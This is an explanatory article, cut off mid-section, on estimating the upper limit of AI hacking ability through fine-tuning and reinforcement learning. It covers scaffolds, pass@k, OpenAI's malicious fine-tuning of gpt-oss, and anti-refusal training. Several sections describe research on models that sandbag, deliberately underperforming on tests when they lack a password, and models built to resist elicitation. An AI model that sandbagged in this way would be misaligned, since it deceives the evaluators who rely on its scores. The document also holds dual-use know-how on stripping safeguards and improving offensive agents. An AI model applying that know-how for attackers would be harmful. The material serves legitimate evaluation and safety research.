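# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a way to estimate the upper limit of AI hacking ability

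## Measuring hacking ability by prompting a model and by training it

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are ways to train a language model further after its developer has built it. Developers use them to make models more helpful and skilled. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can also use them to estimate the most hacking ability an attacker could get out of a model. They do this by training the model on hacking tasks and measuring how well it then performs.

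Evaluators usually leave the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) unchanged, give the model written instructions and some software tools, and count the tasks it completes. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can also retrain the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights, then anyone with the money and expertise for a training run can do this. Evaluators disagree about whether they should do such training themselves, and about what they could conclude from the resulting score.

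### Why evaluators measure hacking ability

The companies that build the most capable models have published frameworks setting out which abilities would call for further testing or extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the cyberattack sections of these frameworks. Most cover two developments: a model that enables people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack with no human involved. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, covers a model that automates operations against reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or one that automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities of operational value. A company can apply such thresholds only if it measures these abilities. The Forum advises using several tests together, because a single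 result is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Decisions about release depend on the same measurements. If a model runs only on its developer's servers and proves more dangerous than expected, the developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't take back weights it has published. In 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the model in its original form and after malicious fine-tuning, OpenAI's name for training its own model as an attacker would. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

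Governments measure hacking ability too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, some before release, and tracks how fast their cyber skills are growing so that officials can prepare.

### How a prompted test runs

A language model only produces text. To let it hack, the evaluator wraps it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold starts a fresh, isolated computer and sends the model a description of the task. The model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, and the model issues another command, until it succeeds or runs out of budget. The full record of reasoning, commands and results in one attempt is called a trajectory.

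*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop is a single attempt, with a cap on the number of exchanges between model and computer. The outer loop restarts the attempt from scratch, up to a maximum number of tries. An evaluator has to choose both caps, and both affect the score.

Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. Human hackers have long competed at them, so evaluators can reuse puzzles from real contests. One set that Wei and colleagues used, InterCode CTF, comes from a competition for high-school students. Another, Cybench, has 40 challenges from four harder competitions. AISI has its own private suite, with tasks graded up to expert level. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before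 April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

CTF challenges are convenient, but they differ from real attacks. Each challenge is known to have a solution, whereas a real intruder often does not know whether there is anything to find. The model's training data may also include a published solution. When Wallace and colleagues gave their model a web browser, they had to block the sites that carried solutions. Each challenge also tests one skill in isolation. A cyber range partly fixes this by simulating a network in which an attack takes many linked steps, and evaluators can give partial credit for each step completed. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.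 In the April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Ranges have become more important as single puzzles have become too easy. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, the security company Irregular cites the saturation of single-task benchmarks as a reason for its own suite of long attack scenarios.

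The last component is the verifier, an automatic check that an attempt succeeded. For a CTF challenge, it compares the submitted string with the flag. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model starts from an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and has to gain full administrator rights. Their verifier uses a random secret, new for each attempt, in a file that only the administrator can read, so a model that reports the secret must have gained those rights.

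Some hacking tasks are harder to check. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must trigger one particular bug in a large program. Such programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a crash alone doesn't show that the model triggered the right bug. A common check is whether the model's input crashes the faulty version of the program but not the repaired one. This check rejects correct answers if the repair was incomplete.

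### Why a prompted score is a lower bound

A success on such a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. A model that finds the flag can do the task, provided it did not look up the answer or exploit a faulty check. A failure shows only that the model failed with a particular prompt, scaffold and budget, and it might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer run. Evaluators use the word "elicitation" for their efforts to get a model's best performance on a test.

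Let s(e) be the model's true success rate under elicitation e, and let E be the set of everything an attacker could realistically try. The attacker's ceiling is the maximum of s(e) over E. An evaluator who tests one member of E measures one value of s(e), which cannot exceed this maximum. A prompted score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could achieve. In practice the bound is not quite strict, because a model can score high on a small test by luck, and a leaked solution can inflate its score.

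The best evidence of how far normal tests underestimate a model's upper limit comes from experiments that vary its budget of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with Irregular that used budgets far larger than normal. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggested that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a risk threshold. The longer runs cost only around $10 each on average.

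Low token budgets reduce performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. With the same weights, one recent model had a horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

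AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, is a more ambiguous case. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI cautioned that this did not show the model to be bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and hardly reached the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of the model had solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the version had changed, this result does not prove that the earlier one had a hidden ability to solve the range.

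A larger budget does not always help. *Beyond Success Rate*, a July 2026 study of the cost of security agents, ran one model on Cybench with spending caps of $2.10 and $4.20 per attempt. Doubling the cap raised the score by 0.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −4.9 to +6.9. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn against being too quick to treat a flat result like this as the model's limit, since a plateau can also come from a time limit, a cap on exchanges or poor handling of the model's memory. Even if more spending truly no longer helped, a better scaffold or a change to the weights might still raise the score.

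At least one developer already counts fine-tuning a model on the ability under test as elicitation, alongside better prompts and tools. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer also says the effort should reflect the resources of the attackers in question.

### Removing refusals and adding skill

Training can raise a model's hacking score for two reasons. The model may already have had the skill but declined to use it because its developer trained it to refuse harmful requests, or it may have lacked the skill. Wallace and colleagues distinguish anti-refusal training, which stops a model declining requests without aiming to add skill, from capability training, which is meant to make the model better at the tasks themselves. An attacker could want both. Someone who trains a model for defensive security work may also unintentionally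 make it better at attack.

In some fields, a model's refusals can hide what it knows. On one set of biology questions, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. On OpenAI's hacking tests, the original model never refused, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. o3, the stronger OpenAI model used for comparison, refused only 0.7% of the time. These low refusal rates may be partly because CTF challenges are recognisable as exercises, and the same models could well respond differently to a request to break into a named company.

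An evaluator needs three scores to separate gains in willingness from gains in skill. Suppose a model solves 12% of tasks as released, 20% after anti-refusal training, and 26% after further training for capability. Then 8 points of the gain came from willingness and 6 from skill. An evaluator with only the first and last scores might credit the whole 14-point rise to new skill. This mistake is easy to make because capability training also tends to reduce refusals, since the model earns rewards only on attempts where it goes along with the task.

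### Imitating successful attempts

The simpler method of capability training is supervised fine-tuning, further training of a model to imitate example trajectories. A verifier makes it possible to produce the examples automatically:

1. The model attempts a set of practice tasks.
2. The verifier checks each attempt.
3. The evaluator throws away the failures and keeps the trajectories that succeeded.
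4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the reasoning and commands in those trajectories.

In the last step, training raises the probability the model gives to each token in the successful trajectories, given the tokens before it. Nobody needs to write example solutions. Wei and colleagues did this on a small scale, with a single pass through 54 practice challenges producing 33 successes, which were the only training data.

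Training a model on its own successful trajectories makes it more consistent. A model that solves a task one time in five can already produce a good approach but uses it too rarely, and imitation makes that approach more common. Tasks the model never solves contribute nothing, because they leave no successful trajectory to copy.

One way around this is to use successes from a stronger model. Normann and colleagues did this, and Wallace and colleagues also tried it. But it makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the skill then comes from the stronger model. Wei and colleagues ruled out all outside help because they wanted to know what risk came from the model itself.

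### Rewarding success

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model's rewarded behaviour more likely. It also starts from attempts and a verifier, but it uses the failures too. With a pass-or-fail reward, each attempt earns 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 otherwise. The training procedure must then use these rewards to determine which behaviour to strengthen and by how much.

A widely used answer comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and the procedure compares each attempt with the rest of the group. An attempt with reward r receives the advantage

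A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes the tokens of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and those of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose a model attempts a CTF challenge eight times and finds the flag twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two successes total about +3.46 and the six failures about −3.46, so the normalized rewards sum to zero.

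The formula gives rare outcomes more weight, so training strongly reinforces an unusual success and strongly discourages an unusual failure. If the model had succeeded once in eight attempts, that success would have received an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With seven successes, each success would have received +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes.

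After each update, the model attempts more tasks and is trained on the results. It therefore learns from its current behavior, including its mistakes, whereas imitating a fixed set of trajectories trains it only on what some model did at the start. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* compared imitating successful solutions collected once at the start with imitating successful solutions collected during training. The two methods performed about equally well early on, but imitating the newly collected solutions later gave clearly better results.

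Normann and colleagues give a similar reason for using both methods in sequence. A model that has only imitated a teacher can struggle in situations the teacher never encountered, such as a dead end the model created itself. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering. Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning only works if the model already succeeds at least occasionally.

Both methods depend on the verifier more than a test does. A faulty check in a test makes the score wrong, but in training it repeatedly rewards the wrong behaviour, and the model learns that behaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* makes this point about the bug-triggering tasks, where the check that grades an attempt also supplies the reward.

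### Counting attempts with pass@k

Before comparing a trained model with an untrained one, an evaluator has to decide how many tries each gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the usual way of estimating it. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. Then

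pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. The score on a whole test is the average over its tasks.

If a model succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts at a task, the formula gives 1 − 9/12, or 25%, for k = 1. For k = 4, there are 495 ways to choose four attempts from the twelve, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The model's score on the task therefore depends on how many attempts the evaluator counts.

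Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased to estimate the chance of at least one success in four tries directly from the 25% success rate, as 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%. Their own formula requires the attempts to be independent, and n should be comfortably larger than k, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out. With 3 successes in 12 attempts, the formula gives a pass@10 of exactly 100% because any ten of the twelve attempts must include a success, but this doesn't mean the model is certain to succeed in its next ten tries.

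The right k depends on the attack. Wei and colleagues distinguish between targets that an attacker can reset and those that keep the effects of earlier attempts. Someone studying a program on their own computer can fail a hundred times without consequence, so a high k is realistic. A login page that locks the account after a few wrong guesses allows closer to a single attempt, so pass@1 is the better guide.

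When Wei and colleagues trained a model for longer on the same successful attempts, it became more likely to solve a practice task on the first try but less likely to solve it when allowed many tries. Its attempts had become more alike, so the extra tries mostly repeated the same idea.

### Training gain and its units

The training gain is a model's score after training minus its prompted score, on the same test with the same number of attempts and the same tools. If the trained model gets ten tries and the original gets one, the difference also includes the effect of the extra tries. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, objects to published comparisons on these grounds and argues that a best-of-several score cannot be plotted on the same axis as a single-attempt score at a fixed budget. Changing the number of exchanges a model may have with the computer can even reverse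 a ranking. In the tests by Normann and colleagues, the small trained model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7% when each had five exchanges. With twenty, Claude solved every run and the small model solved 93.3%.

The test should also use held-out tasks, which are kept out of training and used only to measure its effect. Otherwise a model could score well by remembering answers. If the original model often refuses, the fair baseline for measuring a gain in skill is the model after anti-refusal training.

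Authors report gains in several units, and the choice of unit can greatly change how large a gain seems. A rise from 20% to 30% can correctly be described as a gain of 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 50%, or one eighth of the 80 points the model had left to gain.

Normann and colleagues found that their model succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning.

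| Change in score | Percentage points | Relative gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example: 20% to 30% | 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Normann and colleagues, imitation: 40.8% to 79.2% | 38.4 | 94% | 65% |
| Normann and colleagues, reinforcement learning: 79.2% to 93.3% | 14.1 | 18% | 68% |
| Normann and colleagues, both stages: 40.8% to 93.3% | 52.5 | 129% | 89% |

Imitation raised the score by nearly three times as many percentage points as reinforcement learning, and its relative gain was five times as large. The two stages were about equal in share of headroom, since each removed roughly two thirds of the failures that remained before it. Relative gain makes improvements look larger for models that start low, where a rise from 1% to 3% counts as a tripling, while share of headroom does the same for models that start high. Percentage points are the simplest of the three measures,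 and they are most useful when reported with the starting score.

Wei and colleagues report that an attacker with limited computing power could improve performance on InterCode CTF "by more than 40%". That gain is relative to a baseline success rate of 58%, so it means a score of about 81%, a rise of about 23 percentage points rather than 40. The biggest improvement came without any training, from letting the model rewrite its own instructions between repeated attempts, while the baseline was a single attempt.

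Small benchmarks also make improvements hard to measure. On a benchmark the size of Cybench, with one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, a rise from 20% to 30% means solving 12 tasks instead of 8. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 9.6 points, almost as large as the gain. Running many attempts per task and comparing the two sets of results task by task reduces the uncertainty, but 40 tasks are still a small sample of what a hacker might do.

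## The case for training: attackers can do it, and hacking tasks suit it

Supporters of training argue that a score from prompting alone measures the wrong model, because an attacker who has the weights can change them before using the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such changes "tampering" and argue that fully assessing an open-weight model's risks requires testing it under tampering. Fine-tuning is the most studied kind of tampering.

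According to Casper and colleagues, the public can already download thousands of text models that users fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and researchers have found others trained for malicious tasks. With enough fine-tuning, an attacker can undo any model's safeguards. A developer could therefore do well on tests of the released version by adding a superficial safeguard, and Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests encourages this. As of March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing an adversarially fine-tuned version before release.

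These arguments apply to any dangerous ability. Wei and colleagues add two about hacking: an attacker can usually check automatically whether an attack worked, and successful attacks pay well.

### Automatic checks and financial rewards

Training requires some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and for many skills this takes a lot of work. Training a model to write persuasive essays, for example, requires finding readers to judge them. In hacking, the outcome usually shows whether an attack worked. Someone who breaks a cipher can read the message, and someone who exploits a flaw in a web server gets data or privileges that the server should have withheld. The attacker has to recognise success but doesn't need to know how to achieve it. Wei and colleagues therefore think that self-improvement could help less sophisticated attackers as well as experts.

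Normann and colleagues' training run fits this description. Their main reward was for verified administrator access, and they deliberately kept hints about particular attack methods out of it. *MiMo-V2.6*, a developer's paper on its general-purpose model, describes triggering a known bug as a foundational offensive skill that is "well suited to RL [reinforcement learning] at scale" because tens of thousands of confirmed bugs are available for practice.

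Wei and colleagues go further and write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". This is roughly true of CTF challenges but too strong as a general claim. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that existing checks for whether a bug was triggered are not good enough for training. For example, a language model used as a judge can score the same attempt differently each time. Real intruders also want to avoid detection, and a check that they got in does not measure whether anyone noticed.

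Hacking can bring in enough money to pay for a lot of computing power. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware alone moves more than a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers, and companies also pay legitimate researchers for finding flaws in their software. This makes a well-funded effort plausible, but an attacker might spend the money on more attempts with the original model rather than on training.

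### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Wei and colleagues directly compared these ways of spending money. They imagined an attacker with a small, fixed computing budget and no help from human experts or stronger models. They chose the fixed budget partly because of legal debates. American liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models, and SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered versions that others had fine-tuned within a set computing limit.

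The attacker can improve the agent, meaning the model together with its scaffold, in five ways:

1. Repeated attempts: the agent starts the task again from scratch after each failure.
2. Longer attempts: the agent gets more exchanges with the computer before it has to stop.
3. Prompt refinement: after a failure, the model reads the trajectory and writes advice for its next attempt.
4. Self-training: the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful trajectories from practice tasks.
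5. Workflow refinement: the model proposes changes to the scaffold, such as how the agent plans and uses its tools, and the attacker keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

Self-training and workflow refinement use computing power before the attack, and the other three use it during the attack. Wei and colleagues found that none of seven earlier evaluations tested anything beyond repeated and longer attempts. For example, OpenAI allowed o3 and o4-mini 12 tries per task, and Anthropic allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 30.

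The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight programming model, and InterCode CTF, a set of high-school hacking challenges. Wei and colleagues removed ten broken tasks and divided the rest by difficulty into 54 development tasks for practice and 36 held-out test tasks. The 58% baseline comes from the test tasks, with one attempt of up to 20 exchanges per task. The attacker had eight hours of computing time on an H100, a chip used in AI data centres. That time cost less than $36.

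Within that budget, prompt refinement, not training, produced the relative gain of more than 40%. The paper's appendix also gives the average number of test tasks that remained unsolved under each method, although these figures come from separate experiments and not from the equal-budget comparison:

| Method | Tries per task | Unsolved after one try by the original agent (of 36) | Unsolved with the method (of 36) |
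|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 10 | 15.1 | 7.0 |
| Prompt refinement | 10 | 16.2 | 6.7 |
| Longer attempts (30 exchanges) | 1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Workflow refinement, two rounds | 1 | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Self-training, 5 epochs | 1 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Self-training, 10 epochs | 1 | 16.2 | 16.6 |

After ten tries, prompt refinement had solved only 0.3 more tasks than plain repetition, so most of its gain over the baseline came from the extra tries rather than from the advice the model wrote for itself.

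The evidence on self-training is mixed and doesn't establish that it improved the model's chance of success on a single attempt. In the main text, Wei and colleagues report that five epochs on 33 successful trajectories made the model better at the test tasks, whatever number of attempts they counted, which they call surprising given so few examples. But the table shows slightly more failures after training than before. That difference of about half a task is probably noise, since the two figures for the original agent differ by more than a whole task.

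Training for too long is more clearly harmful. Ten epochs made the model's attempts more alike and made it get stuck more often. The average number of tasks on which it repeated the same output until it ran out of exchanges doubled, from 0.9 to 1.8.

The small budget also put self-training at a disadvantage. Collecting the successful trajectories, fine-tuning the model and running it once on the test tasks took 7.1 of the eight hours, which left time for at most three more attempts per task. An attacker who skipped training could make 33 attempts per task. A larger budget would favour training more, because the attacker can train the model once and then use it against many targets. The training was a single round of imitation with no reinforcement learning, so the result is only weak evidence about what a serious training run could achieve.

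These experiments strongly support testing more than a single prompted attempt, but they support training less strongly. At a minimum, Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to keep increasing the number of attempts and exchanges until the score stops rising, and to show that it has stopped. Evaluators can do this without changing the model's weights.

### Targets that allow only one attempt

Repeated attempts did so well partly because a CTF challenge can be reset. Repetition is harder against targets that keep the effects of earlier attempts, which Wei and colleagues call stateful. A website may block an attacker's IP address after one suspicious request, and a company may start logging more activity after a few failed logins. The attacker then has to improve the AI as much as possible before the attack.

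A simple calculation shows how much this matters for training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and that training raises this to 20%. To have at least a 75% chance of success, the original model needs 14 attempts and the trained model needs 7:

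| Attempts | Original model (10%) | Trained model (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 7 | 52% | 79% |
| 14 | 77% | 96% |

If the target can be reset, training saves the attacker seven attempts, which may be worth very little when each costs a few cents. On a live target that allows only one attempt, training raises the chance of success from 10% to 20%, and an attacker with the original model can't make up the difference by trying again. If the attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 such targets, training raises the expected number of successes from about 10 to about 20.

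Assuming that attempts are independent makes repeated attempts look more effective than they are. A 10% success rate could also mean that the model always breaks into the same one target in ten and never into the other nine. More attempts would then not help, and the attacker would need a better agent. Real tasks fall between these two cases. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the gains from extra attempts shrank as the number of attempts grew.

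An attacker who has only one attempt can prepare by workflow refinement as well as by training. In the appendix figures, workflow refinement reduced the number of unsolved tasks by about three, while self-training didn't reduce it at all. The attacker may also be able to practise. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target and builds an imitation of it that can be reset freely.

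### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Another argument for training is that an evaluator's prompts may fail to bring out an ability the model has. This could happen by accident, or because the model is "sandbagging", deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so researchers study the problem by hiding a known ability in a model and testing which methods recover it.

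The standard technique comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. The models were small and are now old. The tasks included programming and mathematics but not hacking.

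Supervised fine-tuning worked very well when Greenblatt and colleagues had good demonstrations. A single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject on a test often restored performance on the others. Demonstrations from a weaker model usually recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This could be a problem when evaluating hacking ability if a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could write demonstrations.

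Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but much less in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. It failed completely when the locked model produced only random text.

Later experiments compared training with prompting more directly. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on password-locked models, including prompts with worked examples, anti-refusal training and supervised fine-tuning. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective, according to a summary of the results in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

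The experiment most relevant to hacking is a game organised by researchers at AISI, Anthropic and the safety organisation FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a blue team tried to identify those two. One of them, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode CTF. It had learned to imitate a much smaller model whenever the description of its tools was indented by the usual four spaces. Indenting the description by two spaces was the password that restored its ability.

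| What the researchers did to Oak | Change in its InterCode CTF score |
|---|---|
| Tried different prompts | +8 points |
| Gave it the password | +13 points |
| Anti-refusal training | No gain |
| Training on a demonstration from another kind of task | Almost none |
| Training on one demonstration from InterCode CTF | About +35 points |

The blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on InterCode CTF, so the last result comes from an analysis after the game. Even so, the difference between prompting and training is large. The type of training also mattered. Anti-refusal training achieved nothing because Oak wasn't refusing the tasks but attempting them and failing, often by using its tools incorrectly. An evaluator who relied on anti-refusal training alone would have missed the hidden ability.

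Training raised Oak's score by about 22 points more than the password did, so it did more than remove the deliberate underperformance. Some of the extra gain may come from three features of the method that could raise the score without making Oak much better at hacking in general. The demonstration came from a stronger model, it showed the solution to one of the test's own tasks, and the procedure kept whichever stage of training scored highest on that same test.

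Training on one demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, in two cases by 10 points, which made them look like sandbaggers to the blue team. An evaluator who only wants to know a model's upper limit has an easier job, because they don't need to find out why the original score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task under test to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

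Researchers have since built models whose hidden abilities are harder to uncover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked models to find security flaws in short pieces of code. An ordinary model found 71% of the harder flaws. A password-locked version found less than 1% when asked directly and 39% after ten rounds of prompting by another model. After three kinds of brief training, none of which used expert solutions, it found between 31% and 61%, so the best training beat the best prompting but the worst did not. The researchers then built a model to resist these methods. It found none of the harder flaws under prompting and at most 8% after the same brief training, but longer training overcame its resistance.

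Reinforcement learning is particularly weak against a model that avoids successful attempts, because there is then nothing to reward. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning in this way on biology and AI research tasks, but supervised fine-tuning quickly recovered the models' abilities.

### How far the results apply to ordinary models

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it themselves. The results show that training can recover a hidden ability, but not how often ordinary models have abilities that careful prompting would miss, or how large those abilities are.

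Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons for caution. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, while a real model might fail to use an ability for more complicated reasons. Given the password, the locked model also imitated a version that the researchers had trained specifically to do well at the task, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover than it would be in a real model. Password-locking also tests only whether a method can recover abilities that some prompt could have revealed, not how much new skill an attacker could add. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that sandbagging might be harder to train out of real models, especially if they adapt to the attempt.

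In the auditing game, honest models occasionally gained 10 points from one demonstration, which suggests that normal prompting can underestimate a model that isn't hiding anything. Those gains were on science questions and general reasoning tasks, not on hacking. On hacking tasks, OpenAI's training improved gpt-oss only slightly, while academic groups have greatly improved some weaker models.

Training can also make an ordinary model worse. When Finke and colleagues applied their brief training to the ordinary model, the share of harder flaws it found fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%. They trained it on unrelated conversations or a weaker model's answers, which is much cruder than a serious attempt to teach hacking. An evaluator who gets a lower score after training should keep the original prompted score as the lower bound, because an attacker can get that performance by using the original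 model.

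## The case that well-trained models have little left to unlock

If a developer has already trained a model heavily to work as an agent, an attacker may gain little by training it on hacking. Most of the skills a model needs for a long hacking task are the ones it needs for any long task on a computer, such as running commands, reading the output, noticing mistakes and sticking with a promising plan. Training on a few hundred security puzzles may therefore add little. An evaluator who accepts this argument would spend time and money on better tools and longer runs rather than further training.

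The main evidence comes from OpenAI. Before their malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic changes in its general abilities, because the model had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of data. They expected improvements only in the specific areas they trained. They ran the experiment for hacking but left out AI self-improvement, which OpenAI's safety framework also covers, partly because they thought extra fine-tuning was unlikely to add much to the agentic skills that self-improvement requires.

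### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues published results from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, who could collect training tasks and retrain an existing model extensively but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, the researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

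They gave each set of hacking tasks a different job:

| Tasks | Use |
|---|---|
| 264 CTF challenges: high-school level, university level or unrated | Training |
| Cybench, without the challenges that overlapped with other sets | Deciding when to stop training |
| Professional-level CTF challenges | Final test |
| Five cyber ranges: four easy, one medium | Final test |

A model can keep improving on its practice tasks while getting worse at new ones, so the researchers tracked the model's score on Cybench during training and used it to decide when to stop, a practice called early stopping. This makes Cybench unsuitable as a final test, because they picked the version of the model that did well on it.

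During training and testing, the model worked in a Linux terminal with several security tools preinstalled. It also had a web browser with solution pages blocked, and the researchers did not see it use the browser to cheat.

On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the gain was within the error bars. Every version of gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3. On the ranges, all the models, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints.

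The CTF result is weaker evidence that training doesn't help than it may seem. Overlapping error bars are consistent with either no gain or a modest one. The bars come from resampling each model's attempts at each challenge, so they reflect luck in the attempts but not in the choice of challenges. The paper calls them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. Correcting both problems would make the bars wider.

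The ranges provide even less information about training. Every model scored zero on them, so they could not show that o3 was better than gpt-oss, although the CTF challenges did. They could also have missed an improvement if the trained model got further into an attack but did not complete it.

### Why the training helped in biology but not in hacking

In the same study, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology and substantially improved its scores on many biology tests. They attribute most of that improvement to the model no longer refusing and getting better at using a web browser to look things up.

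Neither training the model not to refuse nor training it with a browser improved its hacking. The original model had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

The comparison with biology therefore mainly shows that OpenAI's training procedure could remove refusals and teach a model to use a browser. It doesn't prove that the procedure was good at adding skill, and a different one might have taught more hacking.

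When the trained model failed, it was usually because it was weak as an agent in general, not because it lacked security knowledge. It misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with tools and ignored hints on the ranges. It also abandoned promising approaches too early, and sometimes gave up and guessed. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice did little to fix these problems, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in general agentic skills.

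This explanation supports a narrower conclusion than "training adds little". If the model failed mostly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, an attacker might do better by training it on many kinds of long tasks. Wallace and colleagues did their hacking training only on CTF challenges, but the attacker they imagined could afford a lot of further training, including a broader programme.

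OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on CTF challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The two models may differ in more than their training, and an outside attacker would struggle to match OpenAI's work on them. Still, a rise of 49 points in three months suggests that mid-2025 models were not close to the best that any training could achieve.

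### Other methods and the estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues also tried several alternatives to reinforcement learning. None raised the score by more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

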